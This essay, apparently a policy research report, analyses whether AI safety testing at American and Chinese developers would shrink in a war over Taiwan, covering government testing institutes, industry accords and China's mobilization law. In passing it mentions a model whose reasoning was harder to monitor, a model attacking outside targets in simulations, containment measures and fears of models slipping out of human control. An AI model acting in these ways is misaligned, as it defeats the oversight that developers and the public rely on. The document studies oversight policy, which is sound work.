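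This bias does not obviously explain one difference between the two sets of cases. In 2024, OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI slowed down after something had visibly gone wrong or a test had given a worrying result. Developers seem to save time on tests they expect a model to pass, and to accept delay once they have a specific reason to worry. If that is right, cutting tests does harm that is easy to miss, because a company that tests less will find fewer reasons to stop.

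### From commercial rivalry to war

Commercial rivalry has already shortened safety tests. A simple argument is that developers would test even less in a war, because war would put them under more pressure than rivalry does.

It is fairly well established that tight schedules have shortened tests, but less clear that rivalry set those schedules, though it is a natural explanation. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". But in 2026, when competition was also intense, OpenAI paused training and reportedly dropped a model while its rivals carried on. Rivalry seems to shorten some tests at some companies without steadily weakening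 all testing.

War would plausibly add pressure to shorten testing of models the armed forces want. But GPT-4o's testing was shortened to meet a product launch deadline, and a war could remove many such deadlines. A company that cannot get new chips may be unable to serve a bigger model to hundreds of millions of people, and so have little reason to rush one out. A government might also lend the company testers who know things about Chinese cyberattacks that it does not. Their work could lengthen testing, although the same government might be demanding early delivery.

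Fear of spies would strengthen some safeguards too. In August OpenAI isolated its test environments, encrypted Astra's weights and restricted what staff and software could access. It did this mainly to contain its own models, but a company worried about Chinese theft or sabotage would want much the same protections. That worry would give the company no added reason to study whether a model can help novices make a pathogen, so tests for harm to outsiders might still get shorter.

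There may also be little testing left to cut, which weakens the conclusion that tests would shrink further. Cancelling Apollo's work on Astra would have saved three days at most. Dropping a staged release like Astra's would also save little time, since The Next Web (2026) reported that the model would reach ordinary paying users within days of the first organizations. A developer would save more by dropping the measures OpenAI added or used in 2026: holds on big training runs, monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power, and the decision to skip a model and wait for the next. A wartime developer that needed time or chips would probably cut these measures first, and its system card could still list as many tests as before.

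Waiting is also easier in peacetime. OpenAI could give up GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had a good model on sale and a replacement due in seven weeks. A six-week war would end before that replacement arrived. Officials who believed that the withheld model could stop a Chinese cyberattack would press hard for it. The company would then have to weigh a known problem with the model against lives that might be lost if it refused, a choice that none of the peacetime cases involved.

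OpenAI's release of Astra suggests how much would depend on judgement in wartime. The company found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but released it anyway because it did better on alignment tests. OpenAI said it would not accept further deterioration beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not state the limit. A war would give the company a reason to relax that limit, which would be easy to do because it is unstated.

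The peacetime record makes it likely that, in a war of a year or more, some American developer would give outside testers less time than they had in 2026, or publish its results later. That record is much weaker evidence that developers would release a model after their own tests had found a serious problem. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly chose not to release such a model, but it made that choice in peacetime.

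### Better evidence

Developers could improve this record with little effort by publishing the dates of their tests. System cards usually include scores but rarely the start and end dates of each test, the model version tested or the number of testers. OpenAI's note about Apollo's three days is a useful exception. If companies published the planned length of each test beforehand and the actual length afterwards, outsiders could see whether a deadline had shortened a test. They could also compare the length of the same test from one model to the next, which would settle much of the argument over the Financial Times report.

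With dates like these, researchers could check whether American developers test for less time in the weeks after a Chinese model arrives sooner than expected, which is probably the nearest peacetime equivalent to wartime pressure. The cases so far are too few and too messy to show anything. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in the week the Chinese model Kimi K2 appeared. It released GPT-5.5 in the same week that the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, but the releases were so close together that V4 can hardly have affected the testing.

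Independent evaluators working inside the companies could see decisions that are never reported in a system card, such as dropping a proposed test. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

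The terms of an outside evaluation matter as much as the evaluator's access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. At Anthropic in October, METR was freer to tell readers what it could not show them, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An exercise could test the wartime decision more directly. The executives, safety staff and officials who would make that decision could work through a scenario in which a model needs eight weeks of testing, the government wants it in four, and a worrying result arrives in the third week. Their choices would be an imperfect guide, because people behave differently when nothing is at stake. But the exercise would show who has the authority to refuse, which tests the participants would give up first, and whether anyone writes the decision down.

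## Government AI testing institutes and their role in a war

Government testers could slow a rushed release or help it go ahead. American developers deal mainly with two testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both test frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Both have moved closer to the security agencies since 2025, and in a war over Taiwan that would affect what they tested and whom they told about the results.

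### From safety to security

Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The research changed less than the new name might suggest. In 2026 the institute was still studying questions about accident risk, such as how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and why the model attacked outside targets in simulations.

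The US body also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on risks it could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it jobs that had little to do with the safety of American models, including comparing them with rival countries' AI and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI kept testing, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding AI up. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

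CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to an Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That might pay for 30 or 40 specialists, with nothing left for computers. CAISI's budget is also less than half of what Scott Alexander assumed a single large company would spend on legally required tests. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, but Koopman's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026) notes that several of its employees have reportedly been off work with stress.

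CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

### What CAISI sees and what the public sees

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies may take part. This access gives the government a better view of what a model can do than most outside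 evaluators get. Government testers also handle the most dangerous version of each model, so they need good security.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. If five developers each released a model every 11 weeks, which is Anthropic's recent average, their releases alone would about match that rate. The comparison is rough because evaluations vary in size, but it suggests that CAISI has little capacity for the extra work a war would bring.

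A second arrangement came out of EO 14409, the June order on voluntary access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. The framework covers how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and it reportedly gives the government access up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put their top models through them, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

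Thirty days is a maximum, though, and the White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether a three-day review would satisfy it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress were already criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August. Advocacy groups argued in a letter to the administration that if the government is going to review frontier models, the public has to be able to oversee the government (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

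CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. The request may mean little more than regular briefings, which any president would want about models that can hack into banks. But an acting director with a small budget and no published results would find it hard to resist pressure from the White House over a finding it disliked.

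### The accord and the companies' auditors

For most other checks, the administration relies on the companies. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
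2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

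The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a war began in February 2027, a company could have met every deadline before its auditor had completed an assessment, and could then ask the auditor to wait.

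Scott Kupor, one of the officials overseeing the accord, argues that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which could make them as effective as government oversight. This is plausible in peacetime, because directors who ignored an auditor's written warning would be in a weak position if investors later sued. In a war, however, the company might be unable to tell its investors about a classified military project, and many of them would welcome the contract.

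During a war, a developer that found a serious fault in a new model might have to report it to the Pentagon while the Pentagon was waiting for that model. The accord falls under Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its vice chairs, the Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is building the system through which developers will report breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents. Curi counts Michael among the officials most wary of slowing development, while the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff have encouraged some oversight.

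### A gatekeeper that can delay release

In a war, the government could use its testers to decide when a model is released and who gets access to it. No US law gives CAISI that power. In May the administration reportedly considered requiring clearance before new models are released, but the June order left reviews voluntary.

Officials have had more control in practice than this implies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

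In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Koopman reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied already, since it had not given UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed an October 11 report by the Telegraph.

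The official's reason was sensible, since a government would want to repair its own systems before more people get hold of a model that can find flaws in widely used software. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel. Suppose a developer has cut its eight-week plan to four weeks and the US review takes most of that time. British testers would then receive the model around the day the public did, even though nobody had formally cancelled their work. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story, and 17 days would be a large part of a six-week war.

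Of the three roles, gatekeeping is the most likely to protect the public, because a gatekeeper has a reason to say no. It is also the only role that could make testing longer than the developer had planned. But the current framework covers hacking, so hacking tests would come first. An eight-week laboratory study of biology novices cannot fit into a 30-day review, and work on whether a model hides its intentions might not fit either. Officials could also approve a model early, since a small staff with a secret rulebook could hardly insist on finishing the tests if the White House wanted the model for the war.

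### A fast-track certifier for military users

The armed forces would want to know quickly whether a new model was fit to use. The Pentagon approves its own systems, so CAISI cannot certify a model for it, but CAISI already has much of what a certifier would need. It sees models before release, can test them in classified settings and works with experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. Hegseth wants one office's approval to carry over to others, so a favourable report from CAISI could save the Pentagon weeks.

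Tests on a model with its safeguards removed would be especially useful here, because military users may want a version that refuses less.

If an evaluator finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, the official who decides on its release has a reason to hold it back, but a commander planning operations against China has a reason to want it sooner. Evaluators on loan from military agencies would presumably report to both. The Pentagon reported poorly on the drugs it gave troops in the Gulf War, which suggests that a civilian certifier of military AI would need its own access to records of how the model behaved in use.

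This arrangement would most weaken testing for risks to the public. Soldiers need to know whether a model is reliable, whether it leaks secrets and whether an enemy can hijack it. They have little need to know whether a teenager can persuade it to help with a pathogen. The developer could still test for that, but CAISI would be less able to check the tests. Military demand could also strengthen research on reliability.

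### An assessor of enemy models

CAISI's remit already includes foreign AI. In a public evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that one of the Chinese company's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the testers did not need the company's help.

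During a war, the most important Chinese models might not be available to download. Intelligence agencies would then have to steal them or infer their abilities from intercepted messages and the behaviour of Chinese hackers. The intelligence director already chairs the task force, so combining this material with CAISI's technical knowledge would be fairly easy. CAISI could also give the agencies tests already run on American models, which they might lack, so that they could compare Chinese models with American ones.

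These assessments could strongly affect Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safety frameworks let a rival's progress influence their safeguards. An official finding that China was a month behind might lead them to hurry, while a finding that it was a year behind would remove one of their better reasons to do so. Intelligence agencies can get such assessments badly wrong. In the late 1950s, US estimates of the number of Soviet long-range missiles were far too high, which helped to justify a larger American force.

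If this role grew, American models could get less testing of every kind, because the same specialists would do both jobs. Accident risk in Chinese models might also get little attention, because an assessor working for a military customer would look first for what an enemy model could do and how to defeat it. But a Chinese model that escaped its operators' control could endanger both countries.

The White House would probably want CAISI to fill all three roles at once, but they fit together poorly. Any warning CAISI gave about China as an assessor would be a reason to hurry its work as a gatekeeper, and the military customers it served as a certifier would also push it to hurry. CAISI has so few staff that someone would have to decide each week which role's work came first, and the present reporting lines suggest that a White House official would make that decision.

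### Expertise against independence

Security agencies know things that civilian testers do not. Judging whether a model's answer would really help somebody build a weapon can require classified knowledge, and the people who best understand Chinese hacking mostly work for governments. The agencies also have authority, so a general would find it harder to ignore a warning from the director of national intelligence than one from a nonprofit evaluator. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more support.

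Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so the public would probably not know if someone had. In a war, the government could classify the reports and have a good reason for doing so.

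Expertise helps testers find a danger, and independence helps them report it when their superiors would prefer not to hear. The Food and Drug Administration had both in 2020, when it kept its two-month follow-up rule for Covid-19 vaccines despite Trump's complaints. It also had a published standard and the legal authority to refuse authorization, and CAISI has neither. The vaccine makers had promised to wait for the evidence, whereas the AI companies have agreed to hire auditors but haven't agreed to wait for their findings.

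UK AISI has one advantage over CAISI in that it does not answer to the White House. It published its findings on Astra's simulated attacks when CAISI was publishing nothing comparable. It might keep that freedom to publish if Britain stayed out of the fighting, but would probably lose some of it if Britain joined. Either way, it depends on American companies to send it models, and the episode in September showed that a request from Washington can be enough to stop them.

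The US government could easily change some of this before a war. The White House could publish the framework with a minimum length for reviews as well as a maximum, and agree with Britain that UK AISI may test at the same time as CAISI. Congress could give CAISI a director with a fixed term and require it to report any review that it cut short, in secret if necessary. A classified report to a congressional committee is a much weaker check than publication, but it would still inform people who do not work for the president.

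## Chinese developers' safety commitments under wartime mobilization

Chinese developers have made safety promises much like those of their American rivals, and Chinese regulators require tests of many AI services before public release. In a war, developers would have to weigh their promises against any tasks the government assigned them under a revised mobilization law, in force since October 1, 2026. The required tests would probably last longer than the promises, but they cover political content far more thoroughly than weapons or loss of control.

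### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. None of the three Chinese companies published a framework by the deadline, and nobody had the power to make them.

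In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic agreement released by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance belongs to a government-affiliated research institute (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). The signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for security (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The commitments do not set a risk level at which a company must withhold a model. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) classes them as industry self-regulation, so each company largely judges its own compliance.

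China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety & Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covers both the launch and the commitments). It is a network of existing organizations and has no known power to make developers hand over their models.

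The most detailed Chinese scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, rather than from the big commercial developers. They published it in July 2025 and have since revised it, but no company has to use it. Testers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can be released routinely, with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory has applied the framework to seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

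The framework's method would be useful in a war because developers using it assess danger from where people use a model and who or what might cause harm, as well as from what the model can do. Mobilization could quickly change the first two even if the model itself stayed the same. A developer that followed the method would therefore have to reassess an existing model before moving it to a military network, even if the model had already passed for public use.

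### What developers did in 2026

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, gave up an unusual amount of capability for safety in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

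Because this safeguard is in the weights, it stays with every copy of the model, unlike a filter on the company's servers. But anyone with the right data and enough computing power could teach the model some of what its training left out. In a war, the Chinese armed forces would probably want a model with those skills, and Moonshot would be well placed to train one because it knows exactly what it omitted.

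DeepSeek has been slower to share its safety results. It released its R1 model in January 2025 but published detailed safety tests only in September, with a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, comparable to GPT-4o's, and better when combined with a separate system for controlling risks. People who download the weights can run them without that system.

### What the state tests

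Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots could, must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and the others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November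 2025.

The 2024 document also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these risks. A chatbot could therefore pass with a high score without anyone checking whether it could guide a novice through growing a virus.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover internal deployment or a model supplied only to the armed forces, and officials who wanted a military model quickly would not need a waiver from them.

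Broader policy documents pay more attention to severe risks. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarizes principles and guidelines from September 2024. A second version of the framework, a year later, added more on loss of control. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision for AI (金, *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, 2026). The same article of the law also commits the state to supporting algorithms and computing infrastructure, and it sets no threshold for developers to meet.

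China may adopt new AI safety rules. In March 2026 the legislature planned only further research on an AI law, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). On November 3 the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It matters a great deal whether those standards include tests for dangerous capabilities and cover models the public never uses.

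### How mobilization would work

China adopted its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and revised it for the first time in August 2026. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) quotes the new definition, under which mobilization means a rapid shift between peace and war that converts economic and social strength into defence capability. The main steps for a company follow from the text of the law, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026):

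1. In peacetime, companies must answer official surveys of resources that could be useful in a war (Article 26). Those with military research or production tasks must keep the necessary technology, data and software in reserve, and hold drills (Article 47).
2. The standing committee of the legislature decides on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order (Article 13). If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can start without waiting for that decision, as long as they report to the committee at the same time (Article 14).
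3. A national commission coordinates the work under the party's central leadership (Article 17). Organizations must complete the tasks the government gives them (Article 10).
4. Companies with military tasks must deliver on time and guarantee quality. Their suppliers of technology, data and software must put military needs first (Article 49).
5. When the threat has passed, the authorities lift the measures by the procedure they used to impose them (Article 19). The law sets no date by which this must happen.

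The government can also take civilian property if its reserves run short. A local mobilization office in Nanjing told businesses in November that this includes vehicles, premises and equipment, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026). Homes, household necessities and the essentials of care institutions are exempt. The authorities must return requisitioned property after use, restore anything they modified, and compensate owners for direct losses. These rules would work for a data centre but make little sense for a model's weights, because the army could return one copy and keep another.

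The law does not mention AI by name, but Article 8 refers to "emerging fields", a provision missing from the opening chapter of the April draft published by NPC Observer (*中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026). In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, an interview by 佟 (2026) for a military newspaper, a National Defence University professor listed AI among those fields, and a second expert said that mobilization now extends to data and the allocation of computing power. In a war that cut off Taiwan's chips, computing power might be what the armed forces wanted most from an AI company. A developer could then be left without the chips to run safety tests, even if it had not withdrawn any of its safety commitments.

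Samantha Hoffman, a specialist on Chinese mobilization, goes further, arguing in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that China's legal system treats models such as Kimi K3 as assets to mobilize. She was writing about the draft, but the final law kept the data and software duties her argument relies on.

OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from a Polish research institute, describes the revision of China's mobilization law as part of long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States, and finds no sign that it belongs to plans for an offensive soon. An official quoted in Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) connected it more directly to Xi's aim of taking Taiwan.

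China could probably use the revised law during a blockade, before any fighting. The Institute for the Study of War judges in *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) that the revision likely lets Beijing requisition civilian assets for operations short of war. The interests that can justify mobilization now include "development interests", which Beijing could interpret broadly enough to mobilize in response to American export controls on chips.

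### Two other routes to a company's models

Officials could get a developer's help without declaring mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence agency could use the law to ask for a model that finds flaws in foreign software, or for records of how foreigners use a chatbot. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights and lawful interests, but a company that thought a request went too far would have little chance of contesting it.

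Military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and research available to its armed forces, relies more on incentives, offering companies contracts, research money and a say in common technical standards. Article 48 of the mobilization law also requires officials to help companies that have military tasks develop technology with both civilian and military uses. A developer that had already adapted its products for the military would be much quicker to mobilize than one that first had to learn what the military needed.

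### Whether a company could refuse

A Chinese developer would be unlikely to refuse an order as Anthropic did. Organizations that refuse mobilization orders or deliberately delay could face penalties and fines, according to Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the party, so a developer could not count on a judge to suspend an order. The revised law also covers military research and switching factories to new products, so the American argument over whether an order can demand a new product, such as a model retrained without its safeguards, would carry less weight in China.

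A Chinese company could still resist quietly. Its engineers know things about the model that officials do not, so they could say that a version was not ready and cite Article 49, which requires quality as well as punctual delivery. The company could also offer last year's model or assign less experienced staff. These tactics would not look like a defence of safety commitments, and outsiders would probably never hear of them.

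Mobilization can also work badly. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, although the country has about 70% of the world's drone production capacity. Domino Theory attributes this shortfall mostly to the difficulty of getting civilian firms to support the military. Copying an AI model is much easier than converting a factory, but integrating the model into a command system requires skilled people and might take longer than a six-week war.

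### What the armed forces already use

China's armed forces can adapt a model with published weights without ordering its developer to help. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including China's Academy of Military Science had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, to answer questions about military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. A Chinese developer's promise about responsible use is unlikely to prevent such adaptation either.

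DeepSeek has since become the more common choice. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek for autonomous combat support. A US official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records, but Reuters could not verify that figure. A tender shows what a buyer wanted, so neither count shows how many systems work or what tests they passed.

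These purchases took place in peacetime, after DeepSeek had signed the AI Safety Commitments. They did not breach the commitments, which do not forbid military use. Because of these purchases, a short war would rely mostly on models whose developers had finished testing months earlier. If any tests were shortened, they would be the military's own tests of how the models perform with military data and weapons.

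### Whether party control would end the commitments

One prediction is that the companies' commitments would lapse on the first day of a war because the party would decide everything. The law partly supports this. OSW argues that, in practice, the revision removes state bodies from the decision and strengthens the direct role of the party and Xi. Company managers have no formal part in the process.

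Transparency is probably the first commitment developers would break. Article 11 forbids anyone to disclose state secrets or "work secrets" learned through mobilization. A developer that skipped a test to meet a military deadline could not lawfully publish that fact, and its next technical report might omit the subject entirely.

It is less clear that testing itself would stop. The law does not require companies to remove safeguards, and the government has no reason to cancel tests that do not slow it down. China was more selective with a Covid-19 vaccine. In June 2020, after smaller trials but before any large-scale trial had begun, the Central Military Commission approved CanSino's vaccine for use in the armed forces for one year. The large trial went ahead later. If officials treated AI the same way, the armed forces would get an untested model early while the developer continued testing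 the public version.

### Whether fear of losing control would preserve them

The opposite prediction is that some tests would survive because the party fears losing control of AI. In July 2024 a plenum of the party's Central Committee, a meeting that sets the country's main domestic goals, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and classed the issue with biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In November 2026 *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative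 outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay is good evidence that party officials can now discuss the danger openly, which would make it easier for a worried scientist to raise it during a war. It is weaker evidence of what officials would do, because it concerns global governance, where China also has diplomatic reasons to appear responsible, and it does not bind any ministry or general.

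Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. China was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, yet it accepted months of delay to control what a chatbot might tell people. In June 2025, several Chinese chatbots temporarily stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance examination, to prevent cheating. When the government cares enough, it can evidently get competing companies to restrict their products at the same time.

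Both cases, however, concern control over people. Keeping control of an AI system that pursues its own aims is a different problem, which testing its political answers does not solve. War would probably make the political tests stricter, because the party would worry about rumours, defeatism and enemy propaganda. The best support for the second prediction would be a mandatory test for loss of control, with a pass mark, in force before a war began. The standards that China announced in November could include such a test, but they do not exist yet.

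Chinese military writers offer a separate reason to keep testing: unreliable AI could lose battles. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the writers doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough, and worried about poor data, cyberattacks and inadequate testing. A commander who thinks a model may misidentify a ship has good reason to test it first. The Chinese military, whose first duty is to obey the party, should also be wary of a system that might ignore orders.

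Other military writers are more impatient. Hoffman cites a March 2026 analysis in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, which said that civilian technology can be integrated directly into the combat system. An earlier article in the paper envisioned large models helping to move supplies from factories straight to the battlefield. These articles concern logistics and mobilization more than weapons, so the writers may have been thinking of uses where mistakes do less harm.

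On balance, the evidence supports an outcome between the two predictions. The companies would probably lose the power to decide on testing, and the public would hear much less about their tests. The government would keep tests of political content for public chatbots, and the armed forces would keep some tests of reliability and obedience for their own systems. As in the United States, no powerful institution would back tests for harm to outsiders, such as help with making a pathogen. Party officials might protect these tests too if they understood that a pandemic would also hit China, but so far they have not made such tests compulsory even in peacetime.

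### Weights that are already public

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and neither the company nor the Chinese Communist Party can recall them. If a war began, Chinese soldiers, American intelligence agencies and criminals anywhere could keep using the model with whatever safeguards they chose to leave in place.

Beijing could stop companies from publishing new weights, and in a war it probably would, to keep its best models from the enemy. Fewer criminals would then get new models that help with cyberattacks, but foreign testers would lose access to new Chinese models just when the developers had stopped publishing results. A model trained in the second year of a long war might then reach the armed forces without anyone outside China having tested it.

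## Whether war would redirect safety work toward reliability and security

Armed forces have reason to care whether their AI works, because a model that fails in battle can get their own people killed. A war might therefore redirect safety work rather than end it, moving money and staff toward the parts that soldiers need. The amount of protection left would depend on which parts those are.

### Four kinds of safety work

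Reliability work makes sure that a system does what its operators intend. For example, it keeps a model that sorts satellite photographs from mistaking a ferry for a landing ship. Security work protects model weights and systems from theft and sabotage. Both directly help a country at war, because its forces depend on these systems and its enemy would like to steal or sabotage them.

Misuse prevention stops people from using a model to do harm, such as making a pathogen. It helps a country at war by keeping dangerous abilities from saboteurs and enemy hackers, but the country's own forces may want some of the abilities it blocks. Alignment work, in the narrow sense used here, tries to find and remove hidden or long-term aims that the developer did not want a model to have. It protects a country from its own models, but nobody sees the benefit unless something goes wrong.

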